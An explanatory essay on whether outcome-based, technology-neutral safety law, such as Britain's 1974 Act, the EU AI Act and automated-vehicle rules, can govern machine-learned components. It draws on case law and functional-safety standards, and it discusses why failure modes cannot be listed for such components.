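# Can outcome-based, technology-neutral safety rules govern learned systems whose failure modes cannot be listed?

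## Goal-setting rules and trained components

A goal-setting rule is a law that states a required safety result and lets the duty holder, the person or firm responsible for achieving it, choose how. Regulators also call it an outcome-based rule. Such rules are usually technology-neutral, meaning the same words apply whatever technology the duty holder uses. Great Britain has regulated workplace safety mainly through such rules since the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, and many other countries have adopted or adapted the model.

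The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces that Act. In its statement on AI work for 2026/27, HSE says that goal-setting law applies "regardless of the technology being used". An employer whose use of AI affects safety must therefore assess the risk and put controls in place, so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE wants AI risk to become routine, so that firms manage it like any other risk. It has yet to publish its guidance on how the law applies to AI. The machines on its work list for the year include a pesticide sprayer that uses AI to identify targets as it moves.

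This reading of the Act is hard to fault, since the duties fall on every employer and mention no technology. But for it to work in practice, somebody must find out how the sprayer can go wrong, judge how likely that is, and do something about it. Engineers have traditionally done this by going through a machine part by part. The sprayer's image recogniser is a learned component, which gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from a designer's instructions, so going through its parts reveals very little. The reach of the 1974 Act therefore depends on whether a complete list of possible failures was ever essential to it, and on what can replace that list.

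### What the 1974 Act replaced

Before 1974, British safety law relied on detailed rules. In 1970 the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review it. The Robens report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 subordinate instruments. Much of this law had followed disasters. The collapse of a mine tip at Aberfan led to a law on mine tips, and thalidomide led to controls on new drugs. The attempt to cover "contingency after contingency" had produced rules that few managers could understand and no department could keep up to date. The Felt Hats Manufacture Regulations of 1902 were still on the books. A new regulation under the main Acts took an average of five years from first draft to promulgation.

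Most accidents also involved no clear breach of the rules. The committee heard that perhaps one in six of the common accidents (falls, lifting injuries, blows from falling objects) involved a breach of a specific regulation. In 1966 factory inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months and could attribute only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches. According to the survey, more regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error. These figures cover everyday injuries and are weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, which the committee worried about separately.

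Its remedy was a general duty on employers that would apply even where no specific regulation did. Regulations under the new Act should state objectives wherever practicable and leave methods to codes of practice, which are easier to change. The committee accepted that an imprecise duty would create uncertainty.

In its opening evidence to the Robens committee, the Trades Union Congress rejected the idea of replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care (quoted in Ashton, 2022, *Reflections on Robens*). The committee's own material gives the unions some support. After the Power Presses Regulations of 1965, reported accidents at the machines they covered fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The committee called this strong prima facie evidence for specific rules, though not proof of cause. Specific rules suit power presses because the injury and the ways to prevent it are well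 known. One test the committee proposed for choosing between a regulation and a voluntary code was whether the rule-maker can describe the problem precisely and expect it not to change. The problems neural networks pose are hard to describe precisely and likely to change, which is a large part of the reason for governing them by goals.

Parliament largely took the advice. The 1974 Act requires every employer, "so far as is reasonably practicable", to keep employees safe and healthy at work and to protect other people whom the business may affect. Under Section 6, designers and manufacturers must also do any necessary research "with a view to the discovery" of risks, and then remove or reduce those risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Their duties do not cover dangers that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* required every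 employer to make a "suitable and sufficient assessment" of risks to identify the measures that the law demands.

When legislators stopped listing contingencies, the job of finding them passed to the firm. The Robens committee wanted this. It complained that too few firms used hazard analysis or safety audits, and that most fixed defects only after an injury had exposed them. The arrangement makes sense as long as a firm understands its own machines better than Parliament does, but it is not obvious that this holds for machines with learned components.

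The goal-setting approach has since spread through most of Britain's health and safety rules. HSE's *Innovation in regulation* (2017) reported that the regulator had removed or improved about 84 per cent of health and safety regulations after a review in 2011, and that the "final layers" of prescriptive law had gone. That last claim was put strongly, since HSE's current account of its approach still includes two exceptions. Some higher-risk work carries specific requirements, and some activities may not begin without HSE's consent.

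### Four kinds of rule

"Goal-setting" and "prescriptive" are loose labels. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), part of a study of safety regulation in high-hazard industries, sorts rules more carefully into four types, using two distinctions. The first is whether a rule requires a means or an end. The second is whether it targets one narrow contributor to the problem (the "micro" level) or the whole problem (the "macro" level).

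| Type | What the rule fixes | Example | Usual name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow means | One action or design | Build the pipeline from a specified grade of steel | Prescriptive rule |
| Narrow end | One measurable result | Be able to evacuate the building within a set time | Performance standard |
| Broad means | A process for managing the whole risk | Establish and run a safety management programme | Management-based regulation |
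| Broad end | The overall result | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | General duty |

Under this classification, the general duty in the 1974 Act sets a broad end, and the 1999 regulations require a broad means, risk assessment. Such combinations are normal, and the National Academies observe that regulators tend to use management rules alongside narrow rules aimed at particular risks.

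The types of rule differ in who has to understand the danger. A regulator who specifies the steel for a pipeline must know why pipelines burst, but one who imposes a general duty can know much less, because the threat of liability gives the firm a reason to work it out. The National Academies give the example of a cleaner who puts a warning sign on a wet floor. A general duty can lead the cleaner to do this without a rule about signs, but only because the cleaner can foresee that someone might slip.

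In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum point out that regulation works by generalising, and so assumes a fairly stable class of products whose problems have "reasonably well-understood causes". AI products vary too much in design and use, and change too fast, for one set of fixed standards to fit them all. Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation, but they allow an exception for narrow tasks. A car's AI-assisted brakes, for example, can still face the same braking test as any others. This exception matters because the tester need not know how the brakes might fail. But a braking test is informative because stopping distance depends on a few things, such as speed and road surface. Whether the car will brake for every pedestrian it meets depends on far more conditions than a test track can reproduce.

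### Hazards, failure modes and triggering conditions

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car not braking for a person in its path. A failure mode is a way in which a component comes to behave wrongly, such as a brake line leaking so that the pedal has no effect. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the world that makes a component give a wrong output even though it has no fault. For example, low sun behind a pedestrian might wash out the camera image. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 deals with dangers from triggering conditions, where a system runs as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities.

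Engineers can usually trace a designed component to a hazard in a few steps. For example, a power press may have a guard and a switch that lets the press run only when the guard is shut.

- Part: the switch contacts.
- Fault: the contacts weld together.
- Effect: the controller receives a "guard shut" signal while the guard stands open, and the press can close on a hand.

An engineer looks up how often a switch's contacts weld, adds a second switch of a different type, and moves on to the return spring. Because the parts list is finite, the analysis ends, producing a table of faults with a rate and a remedy for each. Together, the rates give a rough estimate of the hazard.

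Now suppose the manufacturer replaces the switch with a camera and a neural network that has learned to recognise a hand near the press. The network passes the image through layers of simple arithmetic that use adjustable numbers called weights. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that training alters millions or billions of these weights to reduce a score of the network's errors on its training data. The engineer can still analyse the camera and the cable part by part, but cannot analyse the network this way, for three reasons.

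The network has no written specification. For ordinary software, someone writes down what the program must do, and a reviewer can check the code against it. The nearest equivalent here is a set of labelled photographs. Nobody has written down what makes a patch of pixels a hand, or whether a hand in an oily glove counts. The National Academies note that the established safeguards against design errors in software are therefore generally incompatible with machine learning.

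The weights also do not record design decisions. A welded contact departs from the drawing, but when the network misses a gloved hand, every weight may hold exactly the value that training gave it. The National Academies accept that one can see a network extracting informative features from an image, but say it is difficult to determine how the network defines them. An inspector therefore cannot look for gaps by examining the weights. Researchers are working on ways to extract causal explanations from them.

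The last obstacle is the number of possible inputs. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, or roughly 10^24,000. Nearly all of these are noise that no camera will ever produce, but that is of limited help because nobody can say where the realistic images stop. Compared pixel by pixel, every photograph is far from every other, so it is hard even to define when training data covers the possibilities. Tiny changes to an image can also change how a network labels it. In a well-known demonstration, an alteration too slight for the eye to notice led a network to label a school bus as an ostrich.

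Large conventional programs also contain errors that nobody has listed, and the usual response has been to require more rigorous development where a failure could do more harm. But an engineer can generally trace a conventional program's wrong output to a line of code, and that line to a requirement.

### Listing, bounding and tracing

The analysis of the guard switch gives the engineer a list of failure modes, the cause of each, and a bound on their total risk. A safety rule may depend on any one of these without the others, though they are easy to conflate because the analysis produces them together.

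Listing is the most demanding in principle. The National Academies describe the core of safety engineering as the effort "to exhaustively identify all potential harms" and to assess the severity and probability of each. But there are fewer harms than failure modes. An engineer can list a crushed hand as a potential harm of the camera-guarded press without knowing any of the reasons the network might fail to detect a hand.

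A firm can sometimes bound a system's risk without listing the ways it could fail. If it runs a thousand presses for ten years and counts the injuries, it can estimate the injury rate without knowing the causes. That estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and learned components can be very sensitive to changes in conditions. The National Academies describe a drone controller that learned to race by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the track changed slightly, the human pilots won easily, although the controller had developed no fault. The theorems that bound a neural network's error rate rest on assumptions that, according to the National Academies, do not hold in practice.

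The low failure rates required of critical subsystems are also a difficulty. The National Academies report that deep learning cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, from 26 per cent to under 3 per cent. Standards for critical subsystems can call for failure rates below one in a billion. These rates measure different things, and a wrong label may cause no harm if the system processes another image a moment later. Even so, the National Academies judge the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

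Tracing matters most after something has gone wrong, and it can stop at different stages. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to settle whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or an unknown object, according to Coglianese and Crum's account of the official investigation. That finding traces the death to a sequence of outputs, which gives engineers something to work on. Tracing each output further, to a property of the image or the training data, would require someone to interpret the network.

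The British legislation does not specify which of the three it requires. A "suitable and sufficient" assessment presumably need not be complete, and section 6 of the 1974 Act excuses what nobody could reasonably foresee. That excuse is hard to apply to a learned component, because the maker of the hand detector can foresee that it will miss some hands but not which ones. The maker would be liable for every miss if the test is whether this kind of failure was foreseeable, but might escape liability for most of them if the test is whether the particular circumstances were. The courts must decide how much foresight the general duties require, and their rulings belong with the regulator's first task, stating the goal.

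A regulator or assessor then has to identify hazards, control the component's training, test the result against a target, limit the harm a wrong output can do, and judge the safety case, which is the structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Once the system is in service, the remaining tasks are to correct failures, enforce the duty, and decide whether learned systems need their own rules.

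## Stating the goal in law

Legislators have put safety goals into words in four main ways.

| Form of goal | Example | Words of the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate | European certification rules for large aeroplanes | Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable" |
| Comparison with people | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Great Britain) | As safe as "careful and competent human drivers" |
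| Reasonable practicability | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | Safety "so far as is reasonably practicable" |
| Risk management | EU AI Act, Article 9 | Identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" |

For learned components, the wording of the legal goal determines which failures the duty holder must be able to list and who is responsible for a failure that nobody listed.

### A failure rate

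The guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency publishes with its rule puts "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion for each hour of flight, and explains where the figure came from. Historically there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems accounted for about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in ten million hours. Checking a design against that total would mean adding up the risks from every system on board. The regulators therefore assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aeroplane has about a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

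10^-7 per hour ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per hour

The permitted failure rate does depend on a list of failure conditions. These are effects on the whole aircraft, such as the loss of pitch control, whatever the cause. Engineers can compile the list by asking what the aircraft must do to stay in the air, without knowing how a neural network in the control system might go wrong. Proving that a system meets the rate is much harder, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The same rule also forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic. A designer can apply this requirement to a network by treating the whole network as a single component that may fail.

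### Results and foreseeability in the 1974 Act

The general duties of the 1974 Act set no numerical limits. The leading case on them concerns the death of Shaun Riley, who was driving a dumper truck on a construction site in 2003 when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. There were no witnesses, and investigators never established the precise cause, according to the law firm CMS's *R v Chargot*. The House of Lords, then the highest court, still dismissed the employer's appeal in 2008.

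Lord Hope held that sections 2 and 3 of the Act, which protect employees and other people, "describe a result which the employer must achieve or prevent". The prosecution must prove that the employer failed to do so. Under section 40, the employer must then show, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal applied this reasoning in *R v EGS Ltd* (2009). So if a camera-guarded press crushes a hand, the prosecution does not have to explain why the network failed to detect it.

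Prosecution is harder if nobody has been hurt. Lord Hope said that the prosecution must then identify the particular risk and prove how the employer fell short. An inspector who wants to act before the first injury therefore has to say what is wrong with the press.

Lord Hope also distinguished sections 4 to 6 of the Act, which set out more particular measures and always require the prosecution to identify the breach. Section 6 covers designers and manufacturers, and a government answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament confirms that it applies to AI and machine learning software. The section requires makers to do whatever testing is necessary but leaves them to devise the tests. Oddly, the factory that uses the press is therefore responsible for a result, while the company that trained the network, and knows far more about it, is liable under section 6 only for breaches the prosecution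 can identify.

A prosecutor may be able to get round this by charging the maker under section 3, since most makers are employers too. In *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina* (2015), the Court of Appeal upheld the section 3 conviction of a small company that had designed a road layout for Luton Airport. A lorry had killed a passenger on a pedestrian crossing in that layout.

#### Does the danger have to be foreseeable?

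A general duty of this kind can be read in two ways. If it covers only foreseeable risks, a failure that nobody could have listed may fall outside it. If it requires the firm to achieve a result, the firm is still responsible for the failure, subject to what was reasonably practicable. The English courts have leaned towards each reading at different times.

*EGS* came close to the second. A nine-year-old boy leaned through the gap between an electric gate and its pillar and pressed the exit button, and the gate crushed him as it opened. The trial judge ruled that the company that had fitted the gate's electrics had no case to answer, partly because it could not have foreseen the risk. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling. It held that the prosecution had to prove a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful, but not that anyone could have foreseen it. It made no difference that installers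 commonly put the button there or that no standard prohibited it.

Two years later, *Tangerine Confectionery* made foreseeability relevant again. A worker entered a sweet-making machine to clear a blockage and died when it restarted. The company argued that the risk was of an employee inexplicably ignoring the instruction to isolate the machine, which no employer could have expected. The Court of Appeal accepted that the foreseeability of a danger helps to determine whether a risk exists. But it dismissed the appeal because the Crown did not have to prove that the accident itself was foreseeable. According to The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine*, Lord Justice Hughes said that the sections impose "a duty on employers to think deliberately about things which are not obvious".

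McManus and Balysz (2011) write in *Sweet tangerine* that an employer must be able to foresee a worker being crushed in the machine's arms, but need not foresee the mechanics of the accident. The court took the same approach in a second appeal, heard alongside the first. A lorry had struck a van that was following a litter picker along a dual carriageway, and the litter picker died. The employer, Veolia, blamed another driver's negligence, but the court considered the risk of being hit by traffic while working beside a busy road. In both appeals, the court defined the danger more broadly than the defence did.

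A broad description of the danger makes it hard for the maker or user of a hand detector to argue that a failure was unforeseeable. Suppose the network misses a hand because the worker is wearing an oily glove under a flickering lamp, a combination nobody had considered. That combination may have been unforeseeable, but a hand in a closing press is the danger the camera was there to prevent. On the *Tangerine* approach, it is usually enough that the type of failure was foreseeable, even if its particulars were not. A danger can also be foreseeable when no accident has been reported. Marshall, a solicitor writing in the Law Society Gazette, described a civil claim over unsuitable work equipment that an employee won in the House of Lords although nobody had reported such an accident before.

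#### Where the particulars return

Once the prosecution has proved a risk, the particulars matter again, because the employer can still plead that doing more was not reasonably practicable. According to Veal's *Controlled risks*, Lord Justice Hughes found it difficult to see how anyone could practicably guard against an unforeseeable danger. Veal's law firm acted for parties in the case. CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act* explains that an earlier decision, *R v HTM*, had also made foreseeability relevant to how likely a risk was to materialise. That likelihood affects how much an employer must spend on preventing the risk.

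For the press, the strength of this defence depends on which precaution is in question. The firm can fairly say that it had no reason to add photographs of oily gloves under flickering lamps to the training data. It would find it harder to explain why it removed the old guard, or why it did not fit a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when anything interrupts a beam. Such measures work even if nobody knows why the network fails. A court can weigh their cost against the likelihood and gravity of an injury, much as it would for any other machine.

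The Luton case shows that prosecutors can use a list of missing precautions in place of a list of failure modes. Their experts said the crossing had no give-way lines, was narrower than the minimum for a public zebra crossing, and had too wide a gap in its railings. The company replied that pedestrians and vehicles collide as part of everyday life, but the Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had been right to let the jury decide whether there was a material risk. The experts could draw up their list because road engineers have long had detailed standards for crossings, but experts would have much less to compare a neural network with.

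These cases all involved ordinary machinery and roads, whose dangers are familiar. The same reasoning fits a hand detector because it can make only two errors, missing a hand or reporting one that is not there. A general-purpose AI system that plans maintenance or operates other software has no such short list of wrong outputs. Describing the foreseeable risk as "harm of some kind" would be too broad to help an employer choose a precaution, and any narrower description might leave out the harm that actually occurs. Veal asks how many risks are wholly unforeseeable. The answer is surely very few for a sweet-making machine, but it is less clear for a system whose developers cannot list its uses.

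### Foreseeable risks in the AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must also consider foreseeable misuse and any further risks that emerge from monitoring after release.

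Under Article 9, foreseeability limits what the provider must look for. A provider that searched competently and missed a risk seems to have complied, even if somebody is later injured. Under the 1974 Act, by contrast, the injury would be evidence of a breach, and the firm would have to justify its precautions. An unlisted failure can therefore fall outside Article 9 until it happens, and then the provider has to deal with it.

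Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, criticises Article 9 on these grounds, calling it "inadequately anticipatory" and too reliant on monitoring after release. The criticism is fair, but no law can make a firm identify what it could not reasonably have foreseen. A law can decide who bears the consequences of an unforeseen failure, and Article 9 alone leaves more of them with the public than the 1974 Act does. This gap is narrower where the component has one clear job. For example, a provider of hand detectors could not reasonably leave missed hands out of its analysis, even if it failed to find out how gloves affect detection.

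The wording of an outcome-based rule can still excuse failures that nobody listed. In its guidelines on exemptions for automated vehicles, the European Commission required the vehicles to cause no accident that could rationally be foreseen and prevented. This is a duty of result, but it depends on whether the accident itself was foreseeable, a test the Court of Appeal declined to adopt in *Tangerine*. A manufacturer could argue that nobody could have foreseen a crash caused by an unlisted combination of rain, glare and a cyclist's reflective jacket.

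### The careful and competent driver

Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers avoids the question of foreseeability, because it sets how safe a vehicle must be without listing the failures it must avoid. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" was already the legal benchmark for human driving. Somebody must still decide who counts as a careful and competent driver.

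The Law Commissions, which review the law in Britain, proposed three possible standards before the Act. A vehicle could be required to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Those consulted agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions left the choice to ministers.

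#### Turning the comparison into a number

According to official statistics for recent years, about 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year over about 330 billion vehicle miles, or about five deaths per billion miles across all drivers.

Careful drivers should do better. Suppose, purely for illustration, that drunk, distracted and law-breaking drivers cover 10 per cent of the miles but account for 40 per cent of the deaths. The remaining drivers then have 60 per cent of the deaths over 90 per cent of the miles:

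5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 3.3 deaths per billion miles

The choice of roads makes a bigger difference. Motorways carry about 21 per cent of the traffic but have about 6 per cent of the deaths, so their death rate is about 1.4. The last row below assumes that careful drivers have the same advantage on motorways as elsewhere.

| Reference drivers and roads | Deaths per billion vehicle miles |
| --- | --- |
| All drivers, all roads | 5 |
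| Careful drivers, all roads | 3.3 |
| All drivers, motorways | 1.4 |
| Careful drivers, motorways | about 1 |

A fleet with four deaths per billion miles would be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. If it drove only on motorways, its death rate would be nearly three times the average driver's on those roads.

The target also depends on how severe a crash must be to count. About 30,000 people a year are killed or seriously injured on Britain's roads, or roughly 90 per billion miles, and counting every recorded injury raises the rate to about 400. Lesser injuries are easier to measure because there are more of them, but a fleet that is good at avoiding minor collisions may not be as good at avoiding fatal ones.

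The largest body of evidence in the Department for Transport's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. In 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's researchers found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. They also found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer involving cyclists. At the average British rate, driving that distance would result in about 0.3 deaths, so comparing deaths would have shown almost nothing.

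The department concludes that Waymo's vehicles do better than an average driver, but warns that the results may not apply to other operators or to Britain. Under the invented shares above, an 85 per cent improvement over all drivers is about a 78 per cent improvement over careful ones. The choice of reference driver therefore matters little for a fleet this far ahead, though it could determine whether a fleet that only just beats the average meets the standard.

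#### Why the British draft has no number

The draft Statement of Safety Principles in the consultation paper partly settles this by requiring human data to come from comparable places and circumstances, and to represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". That excludes the first row of the table, but it is difficult to apply because the police record drunk drivers who crash, while nobody counts the miles that sober and attentive people drive. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, has warned that aggregate comparisons can hide differences in driver experience, impairment and driving conditions.

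*Automated vehicles* proposes ten principles instead of a numerical target. Most describe good driving, such as obeying traffic law, keeping control, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. It decided against a numerical target because it expects British fleets to be too small for some years to give statistically significant results, and collision figures would arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. Risk also varies by type of road, and some police forces' data are unreliable.

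This reasoning is weakest for learned systems. A human driving test lasts under an hour and samples very few situations. It works because people who can handle one junction can usually handle the next, and because examiners have long experience of how people go wrong. A network that passes the same test may fail at a junction that a person would think identical to one in the test. The consultation paper accepts that automated vehicles may behave differently from people and bring different risks, so a list of human virtues may not cover those risks. However, an assessor can check a vehicle against the principles before it is released, whereas its death rate becomes known only afterwards.

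The draft sets a standard at the lower end of what the Act allows. When an earlier government consulted on the same standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it, including some who wanted a higher one. Industry respondents to a later call for evidence objected that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way. "Careful and competent" has not been defined that way either. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact version for automated lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter the country's training programme for driving examiners.

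The statement does not yet have legal force. The government published the draft on 17 June 2026 and accepted responses until 9 September. It plans to put a final version before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

#### The United Nations version

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a rule for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185. UN News (2026) reported that the rule requires an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human. The rule's full wording, "competent and careful", is nearly the same as Britain's.

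Britain proposed explanatory text for this standard on 31 May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A revised draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document: Competent and careful driver*, calls the human driver a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". Under the draft, manufacturers should explain how they determined and applied the standard, and allow for national differences. They may compare the system with a reference driver, check it against a set of behaviours, or combine methods, with no approach presumed better. The wider guidance document was due to go to a UN working party in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

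This flexibility is useful because a motorway lorry and a city taxi need different comparisons. But two manufacturers could also meet the same requirement with targets from different rows of the table above. The approval authority then has to judge whether each choice was reasonable, so much of the standard's strictness depends on the authority's skill. The methods are also less technology-neutral than the comparator, because a behavioural test is informative only if good behaviour in the test predicts good behaviour elsewhere, which is a safer assumption about people than about neural networks.

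### The argument over technology neutrality

The usual argument for technology-neutral law is that it lasts. A rule about effects need not change whenever engineers find a new way of producing them, and it does not favour one firm's method over another's. The duties in the 1974 Act, for example, applied to AI without amendment. Ojanen gives another example, the EU's 2002 telecommunications framework, which largely adapted to changes in that industry.

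Critics reply that broad wording leaves firms unsure of their duties and passes the real decisions to courts, agencies and standards bodies. Ojanen adds several objections specific to AI. Large models can show capabilities nobody programmed, so a rule based on a system's intended purpose may miss the main risk. Neutral rules also tend to rely on firms to assess and report their own risks, which gives them a reason to report fewer.

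Ojanen uses the AI Act as a test case. The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators added duties for such models, with stricter ones for those trained using more than 10^25 computing operations. France, Germany and Italy at first opposed this two-tier approach as a breach of technology neutrality. Ojanen concludes that the Act would have been badly out of date without the added rules, and that technology-specific provisions can make a law more durable when they widen its scope.

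The example shows that a law can be neutral in form while its scope rests on an assumption about technology, in this case that every AI system has a definable use. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Ojanen analysed nine policy documents, including the Act itself, and did not measure the law's effects. It is also weak evidence against duties like those of 1974, which apply to employers and their activities and never depended on a definition of AI.

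Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) argues that regulating by risk can disguise policy decisions as technical ones, a further objection that applies even to a neutral rule that covers everything it should. For example, whether to compare a vehicle with all drivers or only with careful ones is a policy decision, though it looks like a statistical one. If automated vehicles did all of Britain's driving, the difference between those two rows of the table would come to more than 500 deaths a year.

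## Identifying hazards when failure modes cannot be listed

Whatever form the legal goal takes, the duty holder must work out how the product could fail to meet it. For electronics and software, most industries do this with IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. Carmakers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 for road vehicles. Neither standard is law, but a firm that follows the relevant one has a good answer when an inspector asks how it assessed its risks.

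### The standard procedure

In a hazard analysis, engineers start with the whole vehicle and ask what would happen if it did each of its tasks too late, too strongly, at the wrong moment or not at all. For example, a car could hit a pedestrian if its automatic braking didn't engage, or stop suddenly in front of a lorry if it braked at the wrong moment. The best-known method of this kind is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP).

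ISO 26262 then requires a score for each hazard on three scales: how badly it could hurt someone (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it matters (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The scores determine an assurance level, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level or ASIL, which sets how rigorous development must be. The lookup table in the standard amounts to adding the scores up. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. With scores invented for illustration:

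- Car does not brake for a pedestrian: 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so ASIL D
- Car brakes hard for nothing: 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, so ASIL B

Engineers don't yet need to know why the braking might fail to do any of this. They consider causes at the next stage, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), where they go through the parts one at a time and trace each fault upwards to its effect, as with the welded switch on the power press.

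A fault tree runs the other way. The analyst writes the hazard at the top and works down through the combinations of events that could produce it. Suppose the press guard has two switches, each with one chance in a thousand of welding shut in a year. If the press can close on a hand only when both have welded, and the two faults are independent, the yearly probability is:

10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6

Suppose that 5 per cent of welds come from power surges that hit both switches at once. Surges alone then contribute 0.05 × 10^-3, or 5 × 10^-5, fifty times the first figure. An analyst who left surges off the list would greatly underestimate the risk, so hardware analysis depends heavily on a complete list.

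Fault trees use a diamond for an event that the analyst cannot break down further. If the manufacturer replaces the switches with a camera and a neural network, the analyst adds a diamond marked "detector misses hand". The drawing is still valid, but the analyst has no number to put in the diamond and no branches from which to calculate one.

Conventional software has a similar problem. IEC 61508 uses four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, each with a target failure rate. The draft third edition of its software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sets 10^-9 dangerous failures per hour as the lowest rate a firm may claim for a single system in continuous use. Engineers can calculate such rates for parts that wear out, but software does not wear out, and a design error produces the same failure whenever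 the same conditions recur. The draft states that the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard therefore grades development methods instead, and calls for more of them at higher levels.

Engineers never had a complete list of software failure modes with a rate for each, and relied instead on tracing the program back to its specification.

### Losing the specification

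Engineers derive a safety goal from a hazard such as "car does not brake for a person", then requirements on each component from that goal, and then a design, code and tests from those requirements. An assessor can trace any line of code back to the hazard it helps to prevent, or trace a hazard forward to the code that deals with it.

A learned component breaks this chain because it has training data instead of a written specification. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, the remedies for different risks also stop being separate. India adopted the report's text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

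In ordinary software, engineers usually design each safeguard so that it does not interfere with the others, and they can test it alone. If a developer adds photographs of wheelchair users to the training data because a learned detector kept missing them, training may also change how the network responds to everyone else, so the developer has to test for the old risks again.

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) take up an earlier argument by Spanfelner and colleagues that some functions may be impossible to specify in full. "Identify pedestrians" is a complete requirement at the top level, and an engineer can trace it to a hazard. But people learn categories like "pedestrian" partly from examples, and no set of rules seems to capture them. Salay and colleagues conclude that learning may be the only way to build such functions, and that the standard should relax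 its demand for a complete specification of them. It could still require partial specifications. For example, if no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, the system can reject any detection that is.

The press is an easier case. TR 5469 points to existing standards for person-detecting sensors, which define detection by measurable criteria, such as how many pixels must return a value within a stated tolerance, and apply whatever software is used. A press maker could similarly require a response to any object above a certain size, whether or not it is a hand, although a light curtain already does this without a trained model. ISO's guidance on risk assessment for machinery, *Safety of machinery* (2021), has a similar restriction, covering machine learning only where the designer has confined it to specific limits.

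#### Counting the methods that still work

Salay and colleagues reviewed each method in the software part of ISO 26262. It lists 75 development techniques, 34 for individual software units and the rest for the architecture that connects them. They assumed developers would use machine learning only inside units, and sorted the 34 unit techniques into those that work unchanged, those that need adapting, and those that cannot apply.

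About 40 per cent of the 34 methods, or roughly 14, could not apply to a trained network at all. One of these is the rule against using the same variable name twice, which has no meaning for a network. A walk-through, where reviewers read the code together, would need adapting because nobody can read the weights. Testing at the boundaries of the input range works as before because the tester never looks inside the component. Fault injection also still works, for example by breaking links in the network to see what happens.

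Most of the methods therefore remain usable in some form, but most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over unchanged apply at the lower ASILs, where less is at stake. The count also reflects the judgement of three researchers, who did not test whether the usable methods find real errors in a network, so a method counted as applicable may still reveal little.

Their proposed remedy resembles the argument for goal-setting law. The standard would state the purpose of each technique, such as making the program clear enough for people to find mistakes, and accept any mature technique that achieves it. In a 2018 follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki adapted the requirements one by one and added new ones to fill gaps. They still described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as "in its infancy".

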